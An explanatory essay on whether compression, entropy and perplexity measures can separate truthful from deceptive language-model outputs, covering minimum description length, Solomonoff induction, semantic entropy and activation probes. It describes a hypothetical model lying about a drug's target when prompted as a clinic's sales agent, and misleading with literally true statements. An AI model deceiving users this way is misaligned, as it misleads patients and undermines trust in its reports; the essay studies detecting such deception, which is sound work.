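# Can compressibility or entropy measures distinguish truthful from deceptive model outputs?

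## What is being measured, and what counts as a deceptive output?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. No step checks the text against the world, and some of the output is false. Readers often can't check it either, so researchers have looked for signs of falsehood in quantities that can be computed without outside facts. Some of these quantities come from information theory, which studies how short a message can become without losing information. The intuition is that each fact in a true account helps to predict the next, while the details of an invented account have to be supplied separately. If so, true material should compress better than false material, and a model's answers should vary less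 when it has the relevant facts.

Whether that works depends on what exactly one compresses, and on which sort of false output one hopes to catch.

### Code length, entropy and perplexity

The code length of something is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write it down so that someone else can recover it exactly. Under a probability model, an event of probability p has a code length of −log₂ p bits, so halving the probability adds one bit.

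A text's total surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, each being −log₂ of the token's probability given the tokens before it. If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals total 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, so here it is 2² = 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

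Entropy is a property of a distribution, not of any particular outcome. It is the average code length of draws from the distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model filling the gap in a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is about 1.3 bits (0.90 in the paper's natural-logarithm units). If the model put 0.9 on "raise" and split the rest evenly, the entropy would drop to about 0.57 bits. Both values depend only on the model's probabilities, not on what the Bank then did.

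Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed per event when the events come from one distribution and the code is built for another. Tosses of a fair coin take 1 bit each under the right code. A code built for a model that gives heads a probability of 3/4 uses 0.42 bits for every head and 2 bits for every tail, or about 1.21 bits per toss. A code built for the wrong distribution always needs more bits on average than the right one. Developers train language models by adjusting their parameters to minimize cross-entropy on a huge body of text, so *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard training procedure as aiming for maximum compression.

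### Language models, gzip and the shortest program

Arithmetic coding turns any model that assigns probabilities to tokens into a file compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, and divides that part again for the token after. In the example above, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, and it takes about six binary digits to name a number inside an interval of 1/64. A receiver who has the same model can repeat the divisions and read off the tokens. The size of the compressed file is therefore the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, plus a bit or two of overhead. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, uses the same formula.

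A general compressor such as gzip, by contrast, replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences in the same file, up to 32 kilobytes back. It contains no information about English, let alone about France, so it compresses "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Turin" to practically the same size. A language model trained on ordinary text can encode the version with Paris in far fewer bits. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of the original size with gzip and to 8.9% with Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. That comparison assumes that the receiver already has the model. If the parameters are included, the Llama version is about fourteen times as large as the original file.

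The code length a language model gives a sentence depends on everything the model learned in training, including popular mistakes, so two models will give the same sentence different lengths.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops, is the closest thing to a measure that does not depend on anyone's model. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, mention a row of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print, and the digits of π, which look random but also come from a short program. Gzip could not exploit any pattern in the binary digits of π. Strings with such short programs are rare. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

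No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, another program could use it to search through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds N bits. For large N, this search program is itself much shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no description that short. A real compressor can give an upper bound on the complexity, but we can't know how far below the bound the true value lies. The choice of programming language can also shift the complexity of every string by up to some constant. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can far exceed the difference between two one-sentence replies, and Grünwald and Vitányi say that a statement giving one particular string one particular complexity is not very meaningful.

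### Four things one can compress

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both measured in bits and are easy to confuse. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004) separates them with an example. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, because entropy measures the uncertainty about which message will be sent. This holds even if each message is a long book whose own Kolmogorov complexity is very high. The same ambiguity arises in research on language models, where "the entropy of the output" or "how compressible the answer is" can refer to at least four different objects.

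One possible object of measurement is a single text, whose code length or perplexity measures how predictable the wording is. Gzip requires only the text, but the model's own perplexity requires its token probabilities, which providers do not always release. When they are unavailable, an investigator can score the text with a different, openly available model, but Pesaranghader and Li point out that the result measures the second model's uncertainty rather than that of the model that wrote the answer.

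Another measure is the spread of a model's answers to one question. The investigator asks the question many times and counts how often each answer appears. If seven of ten replies give one answer and the other three give another, the entropy is 0.88 bits; if all ten agree, it is zero. Semantic entropy is a measure of this type that counts meanings instead of wordings. Token probabilities make the estimate more precise, but counting is enough, so anyone who can query the model can use this measure.

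One can also compress a set of claims together. If the claims bear on each other, the later ones take few bits to encode once the earlier ones are known. For example, after "Aberdeen is north of Leeds" and "Leeds is north of Dover", the sentence "Aberdeen is north of Dover" adds nothing new, while its denial would take many bits. Mutual predictability, a measure of this kind, is how well a model can predict each answer in a set from all the others. It requires token probabilities from a model, though not necessarily the one that produced the claims.

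The last thing to measure is the model's hidden state. As a model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which may carry information that never reaches the reply. Researchers can measure how spread out or compressible the activations are, or train a small classifier on them, called a probe. In the usual method, described in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, researchers give the model statements that people have labelled true or false, record the activations at the last token (the only place where information from all the words has arrived), and train the probe to predict the label. These measurements require access to the running model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer has published the parameters or agrees to cooperate.

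In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) divide access for lie detection into levels. The lowest is the text of the reply, followed by the word probabilities and then the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and moving inward. Each level includes the ones below it. Repeated sampling needs only the text but requires extra queries. Companies tend to resist giving access to the higher levels, citing trade secrets and privacy, so the choice of measure depends partly on who is measuring.

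### One question, answered falsely in several ways

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Suppose someone asks a model what sotorasib targets and the model replies "KRAS G12D", which is a different mutant form. The reply is false, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone what kind of falsehood it is.

A wrong answer may be a confabulation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this word in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked their question about sotorasib, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D under identical instructions.

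Or the model may answer G12D every time, perhaps because its training texts contained the mistake. This is a stable error, meaning that the model gives the false answer repeatedly and with high probability, and has no contrary belief. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for what it calls self-consistent errors. The test takes the answer the model produces when it always picks the most probable token, samples fifteen more answers with some randomness, and counts an error as self-consistent if all sixteen answers mean the same thing. By definition, repeated answers disagree for a confabulation and agree for a stable error. The test does not check what the model believes, so a lie that the model told reliably would also pass.

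Papers define "confabulation" differently, so comparing their results requires translating the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it only for a confident answer that stays wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". By their definition, the stable error about sotorasib is a confabulation and the wavering one is not, which is nearly the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues mean. A model that gave a new wrong answer each time and never the right one would be confabulating in both senses.

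A model lies only if it represents its own statement as false. For example, it might answer G12C when asked plainly, but G12D when the prompt casts it as a sales agent for a clinic whose patients carry the G12D mutation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. As an observable substitute for belief, it uses the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. It asks the neutral question three times and records "no belief" if the answers conflict.

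*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie slightly differently, as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. The model must hold that belief in the same context in which it makes the statement. In the paper's example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour, which is hard to verify.

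The condition about context matters for a borderline case. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) describes a model giving a wrong answer with high certainty even though it has the correct knowledge. If the model doesn't use that knowledge when it produces the answer, the case looks more like a slip than a lie, but it doesn't fit the definition of a stable error well either.

Finally, the sales agent could say, "Sotorasib acts on a mutant form of KRAS, and G12D is a mutant form of KRAS." Both halves are true, but a patient with G12D would probably conclude, wrongly, that sotorasib acts on G12D. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pragmatic distortion and lists it alongside fabrication (asserting something false) and omission (leaving out what the recipient needed to know).

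### Falsehood, lies and deception come apart

Definitions differ on how much of this counts as deception. Shi and colleagues include any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so an innocent but persistent error qualifies. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception, exclude ordinary mistakes and contradictions that a typo or a mix-up of answer options could explain. The same stable error about sotorasib is therefore deceptive under the first definition but not the second.

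The narrower usage is more useful for judging whether a detector catches lies, because an output can look deceptive without any deceptive process behind it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and a second to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks like a crime with a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent. Language models also choose their tokens partly by chance, so a model can output a false word even when it gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov therefore looks at how the model ranked the candidate words before sampling, as well as at the word it produced.

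Detecting a lie requires comparing a statement with what the model represents as true, whereas detecting a falsehood requires comparing it with the world. The two comparisons can disagree in either direction. Suppose the correct target is G12C, but the model represents it as G12D. If the model answers G12D, it is wrong but honest. If it answers G12C under pressure to mislead, it has told the truth by accident. A fact-checker would pass that answer and Ren and colleagues would count it as a lie, but Cooney and colleagues would not, because they require a lie to be false. Even a perfect fact-checker would flag the confabulation, the stable error and the sales agent's lie without distinguishing between them, and would miss the misleading true sentence. A model can also improve on a test of truthfulness because it has learned more facts, without becoming any less prone to lie.

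Experimenters mostly report a detector's performance as either AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, so a detector that calls every reply honest scores 0.5 even if 95% of the replies are honest. Interpreting either number requires knowing what counts as a positive. Positives are incorrect answers in the work of Farquhar and colleagues and lies in that of Goyal and colleagues, and an AUROC of 0.8 on one task implies nothing about performance on the other.

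## Why might the truth take fewer bits to describe?

The reasons to expect true material to compress better predate language models. They come from statistics and the theory of computation, and they begin with the problem of choosing among several explanations of the same data.

### The shortest total description

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so a learner can search for regularities by searching for short descriptions. His example is a table of how long an object takes to fall from various heights. Someone who knows Newton's law can shorten the table by giving the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial, listing the heights, and recording only the small differences between the measured times and those the polynomial predicts.

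Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a rule of inference in 1978, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Given data D and a set of candidate hypotheses, one chooses the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D | H).

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H), the total surprisal of the data under the hypothesis.

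Suppose we want to fit a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to write down. A polynomial of high enough degree goes through every point and leaves no errors, but its many coefficients can take as many bits as the points themselves. The smallest total for curve and errors together usually belongs to a fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little. It also tends to predict new points from the same source better than the perfect fit does, because the perfect fit reproduces the noise.

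The MDL criterion can be read as Bayesian inference. If each hypothesis H has a prior probability of 2^−L(H), minimizing the sum is the same as choosing the hypothesis that is most probable given the data. A hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of about a thousand to one in its favour.

Grünwald treats MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data and rejects the conclusion that short theories are more likely to be true. He argues that the strategy can be a good one even if the source is very complex. If the data follow an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly, MDL will select polynomials of higher degree as the sample grows, and they will fit the curve more closely. Rissanen, who invented MDL, went further and held that inference should not assume a true distribution behind the data at all. He therefore didn't offer MDL as a test of truth, and using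 it as one requires an extra argument about where the data came from.

### A thousand questions

The strongest case for such a test contrasts answers that follow a rule with answers that follow none. Suppose a 500-bit rule gives every correct answer to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 17 options each, as a short arithmetic program would for a list of sums. The rule then describes the full set of true answers in 500 bits, or half a bit per answer.

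Now suppose a respondent picks one of the 16 wrong options at random for each question. Each choice takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to record, or 4,000 bits in all, even for a reader who knows the correct answers, because no choice helps to predict another. A reader without the rule must distinguish among all 17 options, which takes 4.09 bits per answer, or 4,087 in all. The false answers therefore need about eight times as many bits as the true ones.

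This gap is strong evidence against random error. There are 16^1000, or 2^4000, ways to answer every question wrongly, but fewer than 2^501 programs of 500 bits or less, so the chance that random wrong answers have a description as short as the true ones is below 2^−3499. If a set of answers compresses that far, whatever produced it was following some rule, though perhaps a false one.

Most respondents give some correct answers and some wrong ones. Suppose 900 answers are correct and 100 are random errors, and the hypothesis is "the 500-bit rule, with one answer in ten wrong". A correct answer then takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and an error takes −log₂ (0.1/16), or 7.3 bits. The answers take 869 bits given the hypothesis, and adding the 500-bit rule brings the total to about 1,370. Each error takes nearly fifty times as many bits as a correct answer, so the false answers stand out when most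 answers are correct.

The advantage disappears when there are few answers. Listing ten answers one by one takes 41 bits whether they are true or false, so stating a 500-bit rule first would make the description longer. The rule saves bits only from the 123rd question onward. True claims can compress better than false ones in a large body of connected claims, but this argument gives little reason to expect the same in a single reply.

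### Solomonoff's predictor

In the example somebody supplied the rule. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction for the case where the rule is unknown, which gives some weight to every program that could have produced the data so far. For a string of observations x, the Solomonoff prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x on a fixed reference machine, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one.) Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe this number as the result of an experiment with a coin. Toss the coin once for each bit of a program and run whatever comes out. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of turning up, so the shortest program contributes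 the most, and M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

To predict the next observation a, the method divides one such sum by another:

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

The numerator excludes programs that print anything other than *a*. The remaining programs have all matched the data so far, and their relative weights still depend only on their lengths. MDL selects a single hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the programs that remain.

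A short argument shows why this works for data that follow a rule. Suppose a program of 500 bits prints the true answers in order. That program alone contributes 2^−500 to M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^−500 however many answers x contains. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each true answer in turn, so the total surprisal of the true answers cannot exceed 500 bits. Whenever the answer the predictor rates most likely is wrong, it gave the true one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of surprisal. It can therefore make at most 500 wrong guesses. That is a weak guarantee for 1,000 questions, but for a million it means at least 99.95% correct. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 errors per bit of program.

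Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 extends the result to data with a random component. Let μ be the true probability distribution behind the data, and assume only that some program can compute it. Then

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

At each step t, the formula adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next observation a. E is the average over the histories that μ could have produced, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, the differences shrink toward zero. The predictor eventually does as well as one that used μ from the start, and the length of the program for μ limits the average total squared error.

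Nobody can run this predictor, because no program can compute M exactly. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that Solomonoff later proved that any predictor meeting such a bound must be uncomputable. Practical methods can only approximate the predictor, and they lose the guaranteed bound.

The theorem strongly supports a link between truth and compression. If the data are observations of a world that follows a law a short program can state, then a preference for short programs leads quickly to the right predictions. The theorem does not guarantee that the explanation behind those predictions is right, because two theories that agree on every observation both remain in the sum forever.

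### One world, many facts

People often reach a similar conclusion without any mathematics, from the thought that truth is consistent. As an argument about bits, it has three premises:

1. There is one world, and all true statements describe it, so they cannot contradict each other.
2. Facts constrain each other. Many of them follow from a few laws, causes and objects, so the ones we already have make the others easier to predict.
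3. A liar who changes one fact brings it into collision with others, and has to patch each collision with a further invention.

If all three hold, the false account needs extra bits for every patch, and the gap grows as the account gets longer.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly applies this reasoning to language models in *AIs Want to Be Honest*. He describes truth as a vast web of facts that support each other, so a new claim in biology must also fit with physics. Textbooks, maps and novels all agree that London is the capital of England, and a model trained on them can use that fact to assess other claims. Someone who lied that the capital was York would also have to lie about where Parliament sits and explain away the maps. One of Kelly's readers compares this to a crossword, where fewer words fit a clue once the crossing answers are filled in.

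Greek astronomers insisted that the planets moved around the earth in perfect circles. When observations disagreed, they patched the theory with epicycles, smaller circles whose centres move along the larger ones. Rathmanner and Hutter use this example to show how a theory can be made to fit awkward data by lengthening its description. A hypothesis that just stores the observations is at least as complex as the observations, so its prior probability is correspondingly small.

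Premise 2 holds much better in some fields than in others. A metal's melting point is connected to much other physics, but a stranger's birthday is connected to almost nothing. If the year is known, stating the day takes about 8.5 bits whether it is true or false, so a model that invents a birthday produces a text just as short as one that remembers it correctly. Many of the facts people ask models about, such as dates, page numbers and the names of minor officials, are of this kind.

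Premise 3 depends on what other evidence the listener has. A liar needs to add an explanation only where the lie conflicts with independent evidence, such as a train ticket or another witness. If nobody kept a record of where he was on Tuesday, "I was in Leeds" and "I was in Dover" take about the same number of bits, whichever is true. He can also stay vague, which avoids such conflicts and saves bits. The argument is therefore strongest when the material to be compressed includes the evidence as well as the story.

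Kelly's evidence that models have such a bias toward truth is thin. He relies partly on conversations in which Anthropic's model Claude described correct answers as more complete and satisfying, but a model trained on human writing could produce such descriptions whatever was happening inside it. He also writes that engineers worked to make models honest, so we can't credit a finished model's honesty to the coherence of facts alone. Finally, he calls the force that pulls a model toward an answer "consensus". Consensus often matches the truth, but a set of claims can be widely shared, coherent and wrong.

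### The speaker and the machine

Solomonoff's theorem is about whatever process produced the data. The weather and the thermometer together produce a series of temperature readings. In the same way, the world and a speaker together produce a transcript, so the shortest program for the transcript has to reproduce the speaker's mistakes, habits and lies.

A respondent might know the 500-bit rule but give the next option on the list whenever a question concerns money. Given enough answers, Solomonoff's predictor would forecast these false answers almost with certainty, which counts as success under the theorem. The shortest program for the transcript would probably contain the true rule, because the respondent used it, followed by a brief instruction for when to depart from it. But the code length is a single number for the whole program, so it doesn't show which part describes the world and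 which describes the respondent.

The second gap in the argument is the choice of reference machine, which can change the length of every description by up to a constant, as the previous section explained. In the thousand-question example, this matters little in the long run, because random errors fall behind the truth by about four bits per question and eventually outweigh any constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that the predictor also succeeds eventually on any universal machine, even a terrible one. But Grünwald points out that over a small sample, the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. Which of two rules of similar length is shorter may depend on the machine, and one could even build a machine on which a particular false theory takes a single bit.

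*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem about which priors are best for finding true answers. It applies to learners that see a few correct answers and penalize any complete set of answers by its description length under some prior. The prior closest to the distribution that generated the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. Favoring short descriptions therefore helps to the extent that the prior already resembles the truth. Qiu and colleagues propose a pretrained language model as the best practical choice, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

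### Language models as compressors

What a language model learns from compressing its training text can help it compress other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

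These percentages leave out the bits needed to describe the parameters, which a strict use of L(H) + L(D | H) would include. A prequential code avoids sending the parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who have the same images, untrained network and training procedure. Alice wants to send Bob the images' labels. She encodes the first batch with the untrained network. Both then train their networks on that batch, and Alice encodes the next batch with the updated network. Bob can reproduce every state of the network from the labels he has already decoded, so Alice never sends a parameter. The sum of a language model's losses during one pass through its training text is also a prequential code length.

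The prequential code also gives a measure of how much the network had to learn. Yang and colleagues take Alice's total and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the finished network. On two standard sets of labelled images, this difference had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between the network's performance on training images and on new ones. So there is good evidence that compression and correct prediction go together. But "correct" here means agreeing with new labels from the same source. If that source regularly mislabelled wolves as dogs, a network that generalized well would do the same.

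AI companies rely on this connection. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing models between companies. He also published results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that they had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. To predict code this well, a model needs to represent a lot about how programs behave. But it is still predicting the code as OpenAI's programmers and tools wrote it, so a perfect predictor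 would reproduce the bugs and outdated comments too.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to connect this kind of training directly to Solomonoff's theory. They construct programs whose output begins with a text x. Each program contains x compressed by a language model with arithmetic coding, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed that determines how the model continues the text. Adding up 2^−(program length) over all possible seeds gives a quantity that cannot exceed M(x), because it counts only some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. Lower training loss shortens the compressed text and so raises the quantity toward M(x). The predictions Wan and Mei derive from this quantity are the model's own next-token probabilities, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token and so cancels out.

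The argument's weak point is its choice of reference machine. Wan and Mei treat the trained parameters as part of the machine, so that the programs don't have to include them. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model of the previous section, this leaves out more than 100 billion bits, which encode everything the model learned from its training text, including popular mistakes. A claim with a short description on this machine is therefore one to which the model already assigns high probability. Showing that a quantity rises toward a ceiling also doesn't establish that it gets close. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, note that Wan and Mei openly assume this closeness in a later version of the argument.

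Zenil and colleagues also tested the claim. If a predictor averages over many simpler ones, its total loss can exceed any of theirs by only a limited amount, just as a 500-bit program limits the total loss to 500 bits. For a simple code with a weight of one tenth in the average, the limit is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They gave 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a class of small programs, and compared them with a code that does little more than count how often each symbol has appeared. None stayed within the limit. After 24 symbols, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the counting code's, the median model's 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's 128 bits higher. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three closest models, which would be expected of an average that gave the counting code a much smaller weight,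 but it kept growing for others. The models may come closer to the ideal on ordinary prose than on streams of digits, but the result is still evidence against the general claim that low training loss amounts to Solomonoff induction.

Even an ideal compressor of human writing would learn what people write, including their false claims. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a study that trained small models on correct and incorrect solutions, states that "models compress text, not reality". To predict advertisements well, a model has to give high probability to their claims, whether or not it also represents those claims as false. The same model could predict "G12C" after the word "sotorasib" in a journal abstract and "G12D" in a dishonest clinic's brochure, and compress both texts well.

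## Can a falsehood be as short as the truth?

In the thousand-question example, the random errors took 4,087 bits and the truth took 500, because no wrong answer helped to predict the next. But a respondent can also be wrong every time by following a rule. Suppose the respondent who gave the option after the correct one for questions about money does so for every question, and gives the first option when the correct one is the seventeenth. All 1,000 answers are false, and the true rule plus an instruction to move down one place describes them. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the false set takes 520 bits, or 0.52 bits per answer, compared with 0.50 for the true set.

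Such answers can still contradict each other if the questions are related. Someone who answers every sum one too high will say that 2 + 2 is 5 and 5 + 2 is 8, which implies that 2 + 2 + 2 is 8, but will also say that 2 + 2 + 2 is 7. Swapping two words throughout a text avoids this problem. In a gazetteer that lists which British towns are north of others, replacing "north" with "south" makes every entry false. But "Aberdeen is south of Leeds" and "Leeds is south of Dover" still imply "Aberdeen is south of Dover", so the entries predict each other as well as before. The altered gazetteer is a coherent falsehood, a set of false claims that follow one compact rule and do not contradict each other.

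### Odds of a million to one

The 20-bit difference favours the true rule by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, under a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit. If these were the odds that the answers are true, coherent falsehoods would hardly matter.

The odds depend on the reference machine. Moving down one place is reversible, so anyone who has the false rule can recover the true one by moving back up. On a machine whose basic instructions express the false rule in 500 bits, the true rule takes about 520, and the odds favour the false rule by a million to one. Program lengths in ordinary programming languages differ by much more than 20 bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, that take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the language. The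 longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, which is 36 times the difference between the two rules.

In other cases the truth is longer on any reasonable machine. A country's capital is usually its largest city, and a respondent who applied that rule everywhere would name Toronto, Istanbul and São Paulo as the capitals of Canada, Turkey and Brazil. The correct list needs the same rule plus its exceptions. Specifying which three of 200 countries are exceptions takes about 20 bits, and naming their capitals takes more. Choosing the shorter description would therefore favour the false list.

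The million-to-one odds also assume that each kind of respondent is as common as its program would be if programs were generated by coin tosses. If a developer has trained one model in a hundred to move its answers down one place, the odds that a randomly chosen model is honest are 99 to 1, regardless of how many bits the instruction takes.

### What outside evidence adds

Independent evidence about the world can restore truth's advantage in description length. Suppose someone checks a few of the answers with an instrument that shows the true option nine times in ten and otherwise shows one of the sixteen wrong ones at random. As in the earlier calculation, a reading takes 0.15 bits under a rule that predicts it and 7.3 bits under a rule that doesn't. Each accurate reading therefore adds about 7.2 bits more to the description under the false rule than under the true one. Three such readings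 are enough to overcome a 20-bit advantage for the false rule, and about a hundred are enough to overcome a 720-bit advantage. More answers from the same respondent can't do this, because they all fit the false rule.

In a short joint description of the answers and the readings, the true rule produces the readings and the respondent moves each answer down one place. This description takes 520 bits, plus a few for the instrument's errors. Unlike a description of the answers alone, it separates the part about the world from the part about the respondent.

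Someone defending the false answers could explain away their conflicts with the evidence with one short excuse. "The instrument always reads one place too early" takes perhaps 20 bits and accounts for nearly every reading, however many there are. But a second instrument that works on a different principle needs a separate excuse, and so does a textbook or a witness. A single excuse for all of them would also be short, but it is plausible only if the sources share a cause, for example if they all copied from one book. A hundred readings from one instrument can therefore be weaker evidence against a coherent falsehood than ten readings from ten unrelated sources.

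### Coherent systems and agreeing witnesses

A version of this problem appears in the debate about coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the alternative-systems objection. For every coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. If coherence were enough, all of them would be justified. The true answers to the thousand questions and the sixteen sets made by moving down one to sixteen places are seventeen such systems, and any two of them disagree on every question.

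Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, which resembles adding the instrument's readings. They disagree about how much credibility such beliefs need at the start. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, provided each has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses need no initial credibility, because enough agreement would leave truth as the only explanation.

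A small example shows what agreement can do. A question has ten equally likely answers. Each witness gives the right one with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. A single witness's answer is therefore right with probability 0.3. If two witnesses answer independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

0.3² / (0.3² + 9 × (0.7/9)²) ≈ 0.62.

The numerator is the chance that both witnesses give the right answer. The second term in the denominator is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer, which is small because there are nine wrong answers to choose from. A third witness who agrees raises the probability to 0.86. With a hundred possible answers instead of ten, the probability would be 0.95 with only two witnesses.

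If the second witness copies the first, they always agree, and the probability that their answer is right stays at 0.3. A witness who copies half the time and otherwise answers independently raises it only to 0.34. Independent witnesses can also mislead if they share a misconception. If everyone who gets the question wrong gives the same popular wrong answer, two witnesses agree on that answer with probability 0.49 and on the right one with probability 0.09, so their shared answer is right with probability of only 0.16. Language models trained on much the same text may resemble such witnesses.

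Lewis was right about initial credibility, at least under the usual definition of independence. If the witnesses in the example were right only one time in ten, no better than chance, their agreement would leave the probability at 0.1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that if each report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and each depends only on whether the claim is true, then any number of agreeing reports also leaves it unchanged.

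### No measure of coherence tracks truth in general

Even if the witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, the more coherent of two stories is not necessarily more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised this problem in 1994, concluding that "coherence, per se, is not truth conducive" (quoted in Merricks, 1995, *On Behalf of the Coherentist*). They argued that one can often make a set of beliefs more coherent by adding another that explains them, but each addition is one more thing that could be false. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin", but all three claims together are less probable than the first two.

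Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that one should compare the probabilities after hearing the reports. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo, which has 10 penguins, 2 ostriches, 188 birds that fly, 10 bats and 790 other animals that cannot fly. Twelve animals fit the first two claims and ten fit all three. Suppose each claim comes from a different witness, who is ten times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. After the first two reports, the probability that both claims are true is about 11%. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 50%, because the third report makes the first two claims more probable, and this outweighs the chance that the third claim is itself false.

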